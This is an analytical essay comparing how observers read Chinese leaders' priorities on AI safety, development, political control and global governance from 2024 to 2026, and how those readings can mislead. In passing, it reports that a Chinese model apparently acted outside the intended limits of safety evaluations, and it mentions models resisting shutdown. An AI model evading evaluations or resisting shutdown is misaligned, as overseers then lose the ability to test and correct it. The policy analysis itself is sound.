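| Frontier safety is a rising priority | Binding rules for the most capable models | Compulsory tests for dangerous abilities | Narrow cooperation, even with rivals |
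| Development comes first | No general AI law soon; mostly voluntary standards | Light, unless the danger is obvious | No agreement that slows China down |
| Political order comes first | Mostly rules on content and registration | Strict on content, selective elsewhere | A shared vocabulary with little behind it |
| China wants influence over global rules | Few new duties at home | Little change | New organisations and initiatives led by China |

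Analysts can hold more than one of these views. Singer and Sheehan, for instance, think that safety has become more important to China's leaders but still matters less to them than growth.

### A rising priority for frontier safety

The Economist made the boldest version of this case a month after the Third Plenum, in *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024). The magazine divided Chinese advisers into "doomers", who fear that AI could threaten humanity, and "accelerationists", who want faster progress. It judged that Xi had sent "his clearest signal yet" that he took the doomers seriously. Its evidence was the plenum's Decision and a study guide, reportedly edited by Xi himself, that told officials to abandon growth that sacrificed safety. The magazine thought new restrictions on AI research might follow, and said these would take China further than any other big country had gone.

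China does not appear to have introduced any such restriction by December 2026. The Economist gave better clues to this outcome in the same article, reporting that most Chinese security officials saw falling behind America as the bigger risk, that the science ministry and economic planners wanted faster development, and that these disagreements had pushed the AI law off the government's agenda.

Singer's forecast of imminent action was more accurate. Within six months of the study session, TC260 had issued emergency guidelines and a second safety framework, and the legislature had added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. But none of these texts gives companies a binding duty on frontier AI risk. Wagner and Zhou had doubted that Xi's words would speed up standards bodies that already had detailed workplans. The emergency guidelines fit their account well, because TC260 had drafted them before he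 spoke. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* predicted tighter rules "in the coming years", which is probably right but so broad that it was unlikely to be wrong.

Singer also thought the session lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association and suggested that the association was gaining influence. He was less positive later in 2025, when he, Elmgren and Guest reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. They called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

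Sheehan made a more cautious argument in 2024, based on how ideas had passed from expert advisers to China's leaders. An expert committee under the science ministry wrote in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, and two years later Xi put nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. After the plenum, an opinion article in *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for general-purpose models to be safe and controllable. Sheehan expected safety work to increase alongside work on capabilities. He thought binding international agreements were "a long shot" but that narrow technical cooperation was possible. Events have mostly matched his forecast, although the agreements with the United States so far have been political rather than technical.

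The latest of these forecasts, and the easiest to check, came after Xi's Shanghai speech in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted that China would step up capability testing before release and set stricter rules on what AI providers could release. By early December, some companies had moved in that direction, but the government had not required tests for dangerous abilities. Less than five months had passed since the speech, so Schaefer may still be right.

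Sceptics object that the leadership gives up nothing by issuing voluntary guidance, so the guidance is weak evidence of its priorities. Chinese regulators gave TC260's chatbot standard practical force, and a defender can cite it to argue that they often do this with guidance. But that standard specified what already compulsory assessments should cover, and frontier AI risk has no matching legal duty for the guidance to clarify.

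Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech that Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and became more active as the models approached the frontier. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) similarly describes policy as moving in cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders judge China's technology and economy. If this is right, a strong new Chinese model should make safety rules more likely, and a recession or a widening American lead should make them less likely, regardless of what Xi says.

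### Development first, with safety as a condition

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that China treated frontier safety as "a secondary priority" to AI development and economic growth, in both domestic policy and diplomacy. The other contributors to the April 2025 forum had also written mainly about development, each with a different emphasis.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China's leaders think they can win by adopting AI rather than by racing to AGI. In her view, this explains why the government improves access to computing power and data instead of concentrating money on a few AGI champions. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read Xi's passage on chips and software as a response to American controls, and thought China's leaders saw falling behind as an existential threat. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, warned against treating China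 as a special case, since many governments were investing in AI under similar economic and geopolitical pressure. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought Beijing would accept even AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Sheehan similarly says that Xi sees AI as an "across-the-board enabler" of other industries, whereas Americans ask whether every incident and breakthrough means AGI is close. An assessment by a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank supports this. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

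People who held this view had little reason to expect a general AI law, and they would have expected companies to treat safety pledges lightly. In September 2024 Sheehan told Colville that the law's text was most likely two years away or more, and the government still had no bill in December 2026. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, which signed the December 2024 pledges, was conspicuously absent from the updated version seven months later.

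#### The test of the American slowdown proposal

After the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry warned of fear-mongering, and the *Global Times* called Dario Amodei's essay a "Cold War script". These responses looked like the clearest confirmation that China put development first, and some foreign commentators concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on safety.

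*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) disputes that conclusion. Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already said in June and July that safety might require slower development. Mainstream Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the government did not respond officially. Amodei's September essay added a call for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", the training of models on American models' outputs. The official attacks came within days and were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had described China.

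The comparison is good evidence that officials were reacting mainly to the attack on China, but it is imperfect because the September essay also appeared shortly before a presidential summit, and the ministry spoke because a reporter asked. Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of China's technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown without rejecting it. Some doubted the motives of the Americans who proposed it, and others doubted that it could work. In private, some influential advisers expressed interest in slowing down as one possible response to frontier AI risk.

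None of this has led China to propose slowing AI development. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, observed after the Washington summit that neither government had agreed to slow down. So the prediction about diplomacy has held, but the September reaction isn't necessarily China's final answer. China might respond differently to an American proposal that doesn't include new chip controls.

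#### Costs the government has accepted

One objection is that Chinese officials sometimes restrain AI. In 2026 they restricted the use of the OpenClaw agent in state-owned companies and introduced export controls on AI, but neither measure limits how capable a model a Chinese company may train.

The export controls also may not reflect concern about safety. In July, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open models. She wrote in DigiChina's forum that it was unclear whether officials feared misaligned AI or the loss of Chinese know-how. Export controls fit the second fear better, since they would leave a dangerous model available inside China.

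Chinese companies may have different goals from their government, which is a larger problem for the development-first account. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories were more serious about AGI than most people believed. He said they see themselves as fast followers and think they can reuse American work on the hard problems of alignment and security. If he is right, a Chinese company could build a system with dangerous abilities while officials were still regulating AI as an industrial tool, and American safety methods might not work on it.

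Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that many Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly through robots that learn from the physical world, rather than through software that rapidly improves itself. Officials who share this view would see no urgent need for rules on unreleased models, because they would expect to have time to watch problems develop.

### Protection of political order

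China Media Project argues that the party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and severely constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It also warns that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a political scandal counts as safer under Chinese content rules, but the refusal prevents no accidents and deprives users of information.

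The best evidence for this reading is the law. Zhang and colleagues think Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, but found that the rules they reviewed up to early 2026 mainly targeted content and security harms. Since 2024, China's binding AI rules have remained mostly about content, labelling and registration, and the research restrictions that The Economist hinted at have not followed. Chen Yixin also put political security first among his six risks.

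This reading has been less accurate about what officials discuss. Even the CAC flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks in September 2026, according to Concordia AI. Sheehan had noticed a similar change in party documents two years earlier.

Someone who holds the political reading could answer that the same agency would probably enforce any new rules, and would do so the way it enforces existing ones. In the interview with Colville, Sheehan himself described the CAC's enforcement of content rules as a "never-ending game of whack-a-mole". He expected officials to punish a platform that let a false video spread widely, but to ignore influencers who made digital copies of themselves. If officials treated frontier AI risk the same way, they would respond severely after a public scandal but give little attention to a worrying test result that nobody outside the company had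 seen.

A possible test of the political reading came in the summer of 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, by Dylan Welch, listed Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among those that had acted outside the intended limits of safety evaluations. A quiet instruction from regulators to one company would fit the political reading, but a requirement that every developer report such behaviour would count against it.

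Political motives could also change what "human control" means. Arcesati pointed to an essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's Shanghai speech, in which human control included preserving human judgment and power. Regulators using that definition might restrict what AI may decide in courts, schools or government offices. Such rules could be worthwhile, but they would not require a developer to find out whether a model resists being shut down.

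### A bid for influence over global rules

Several analysts took Xi's 2026 appearance in Shanghai mainly as a claim to international leadership. Ma reported that observers saw it as a sign that Beijing intended to lead global AI governance. Schaefer described WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. Costigan, writing again for DigiChina, argued that Xi's remarks about respecting different civilisations were aimed at countries without frontier laboratories of their own. Costigan doubted that China would apply the principle consistently, citing Taiwan, which is building a language model in traditional Chinese characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese data and models.

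China has created new institutions, as predicted. Schaefer said she would not believe WAICO was gaining traction until a broader range of countries joined. By November it had gained nine more members, though only China is known to have ratified the agreement.

In 2025 Geopolitechs expected WAICO to replace the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's main body for AI safety governance. That has not happened so far, and WAICO's charter gives it no function devoted to safety.

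China's leaders have often been more explicit abroad than at home, which is the strongest reason to suspect that their warnings are meant for foreign audiences. But Xi has also raised the subject at home. According to Arcesati, he had already warned about loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, though he was speaking about future technologies in general. Lu said Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* gave domestic reasons for Xi's attendance as much weight as geopolitical ones.

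Xi's warning of a "new historical injustice" in AI, the line that sounded most like an appeal to poorer countries, also had a domestic meaning. CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) quoted analysts who traced the phrase to a long-standing Chinese story about the harm of missing earlier technological revolutions. Chinese officials could read it as another argument for building AI quickly.

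#### Comment on the summits

Analysts who expected little from the talks with the United States have been the most accurate. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang found no major breakthroughs in science and technology at the May 2026 summit. Welch advised low expectations for September but urged both governments to build channels they would need later, which is roughly what they agreed to do. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* was more hopeful, suggesting in May that the dialogue could end a two-year freeze and lead to more substantial results. The freeze ended in September, but those results had not appeared by December.

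Concordia AI also drew a good inference from very little evidence. In autumn 2025, Xi told Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing the subject. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* suggested that Xi might want to continue the bilateral dialogue, and the two presidents agreed to one about six months later.

McGuire took the most pessimistic view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writing that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on export controls. China's quick acceptance of the American proposal for an incident channel is slight evidence against his view, but China gave up little by agreeing to an undefined channel. His approach is still untested, since the latest American chip restrictions came too close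 to the November summit to affect China's position there.

A participant in the Biden administration's diplomacy said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials at first gave the Americans "a cold shoulder", partly because they resented export controls. According to the participant, the officials changed their approach after realising that other countries expected China and the United States to lead and that talking had little downside for China.

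If China's leaders mainly want status, they will probably keep agreeing to dialogues and principles while refusing anything that lets foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories. If they fear the technology itself, they have reason to impose costly tests on Chinese companies even when the United States does nothing and foreigners aren't paying attention. A compulsory test of whether AI models can help users develop biological weapons would therefore be much better evidence of their motives than another international organisation.

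### How each method can mislead

Politburo members debate in secret, so outsiders have to infer what they think from public evidence. When Colville asked what the party's top leaders understood about AI, Sheehan answered, "we don't really know."

#### Collecting and counting phrases

MIRI collected statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures and concluded that China had "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on global AI governance since at least 2017. The quotations are useful, but a collection of favourable ones cannot show how common such statements are. An equally long and accurate memo could be filled with quotations from Chinese officials calling for faster development.

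Set phrases are also hard to interpret, because an official may repeat one without endorsing any particular reading of it. In an April 2025 essay on national security, Chen Yixin said that AI and other new technologies should be "safe, reliable and controllable". AI Safety in China took the slogan as a sign that Chen was worried about losing control of AI. Seventeen months later, Chen described six risks from AI at length and did not include loss of control.

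Singer noticed that Xi's description of AI as a public good resembled the language of an international scientists' statement on AI safety, and inferred that such ideas were reaching the leadership. Xi may well have got the phrase from the scientists, but he used it to make a different request. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several policy advisers promoted a similar phrase in July 2024, they were asking governments to fund and share safety research, as Sheehan described. Xi applied the term to AI itself and linked it to helping poorer countries build technical capacity.

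#### Comparing readouts

Comparing two official summaries can show what the editors chose to publish, which may differ from what the leaders discussed. In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Toner wrote that the Politburo did not want to emphasise newer forms of AI, at least to an external audience, which left open what members thought in private.

Lu read the prominence of risk in Xi's 2026 Shanghai speech as a change of posture, since leaders had usually left safety to the end or mentioned it in passing. But Arcesati pointed out that Xi's richest earlier remarks on AI came from study sessions, which outsiders knew only through summaries. The Shanghai speech was published in full. Some of the apparent growth in Xi's concern could therefore come from comparing a full text with summaries.

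Claims that a leader has said something "for the first time" have the same weakness. Wagner and Zhou were probably right that the leadership had never publicly called AI risks "unprecedented" before April 2025, but outside analysts can't know whether Xi had used the word in private.

#### Inferring from placement

Sheehan reasonably used the placement of the AI sentence in the Decision to work out which dangers the party meant. Placement is a much less reliable guide to what officials will build. According to AI Frontiers, many observers took the sentence as a hint that China would create an AI safety institute to test frontier models at home. But the association that appeared seven months later was designed mainly to represent China in international discussions.

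The drafting process may also explain where some sentences on AI appear. A sentence can end up beside biosafety because the same officials wrote both, or because the editors had no better place for it. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether a comparison was intended.

#### Following advisers

Many analysts look for scientists who have the leadership's attention and ask what those scientists believe. They most often cite Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Xi sent Yao a letter in June 2024, and a month later Yao said that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. The Economist described the letter as praise for his work on AI, while Sheehan told Colville that it congratulated him on 20 years of working in China. Neither said that Xi had endorsed Yao's views on risk.

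China's leaders also hear from people who disagree with Yao. The Economist reported that Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who directs a state-backed AGI programme, has compared the importance of AI to that of Mao's nuclear and missile projects. Analysts will expect caution or a race depending on whether they follow Yao or Zhu.

Several analysts read too much into the choice of Zheng Nanning to lecture the Politburo in April 2025. Zheng specialises in computer vision, so Toner concluded that the leadership was not especially interested in recent developments such as large language models. AI Safety in China also thought the choice suggested a focus broader than frontier models, and noted that Zheng rarely discussed large models in public. Three months later, Zheng warned at a conference in Shanghai that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's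 *World AI Conference Recap*. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, or he may have come to the view afterwards, so his research field is weak evidence of what the members heard.

Private conversations with advisers can correct some of these errors, as Sheehan and Zhuang showed with the slowdown debate. But readers cannot check what the advisers said. Advisers who agree to discuss AI risk with an American think tank are also probably more worried about it than their colleagues, and these advisers may have little say when the science ministry, the economic planners and the security services disagree.
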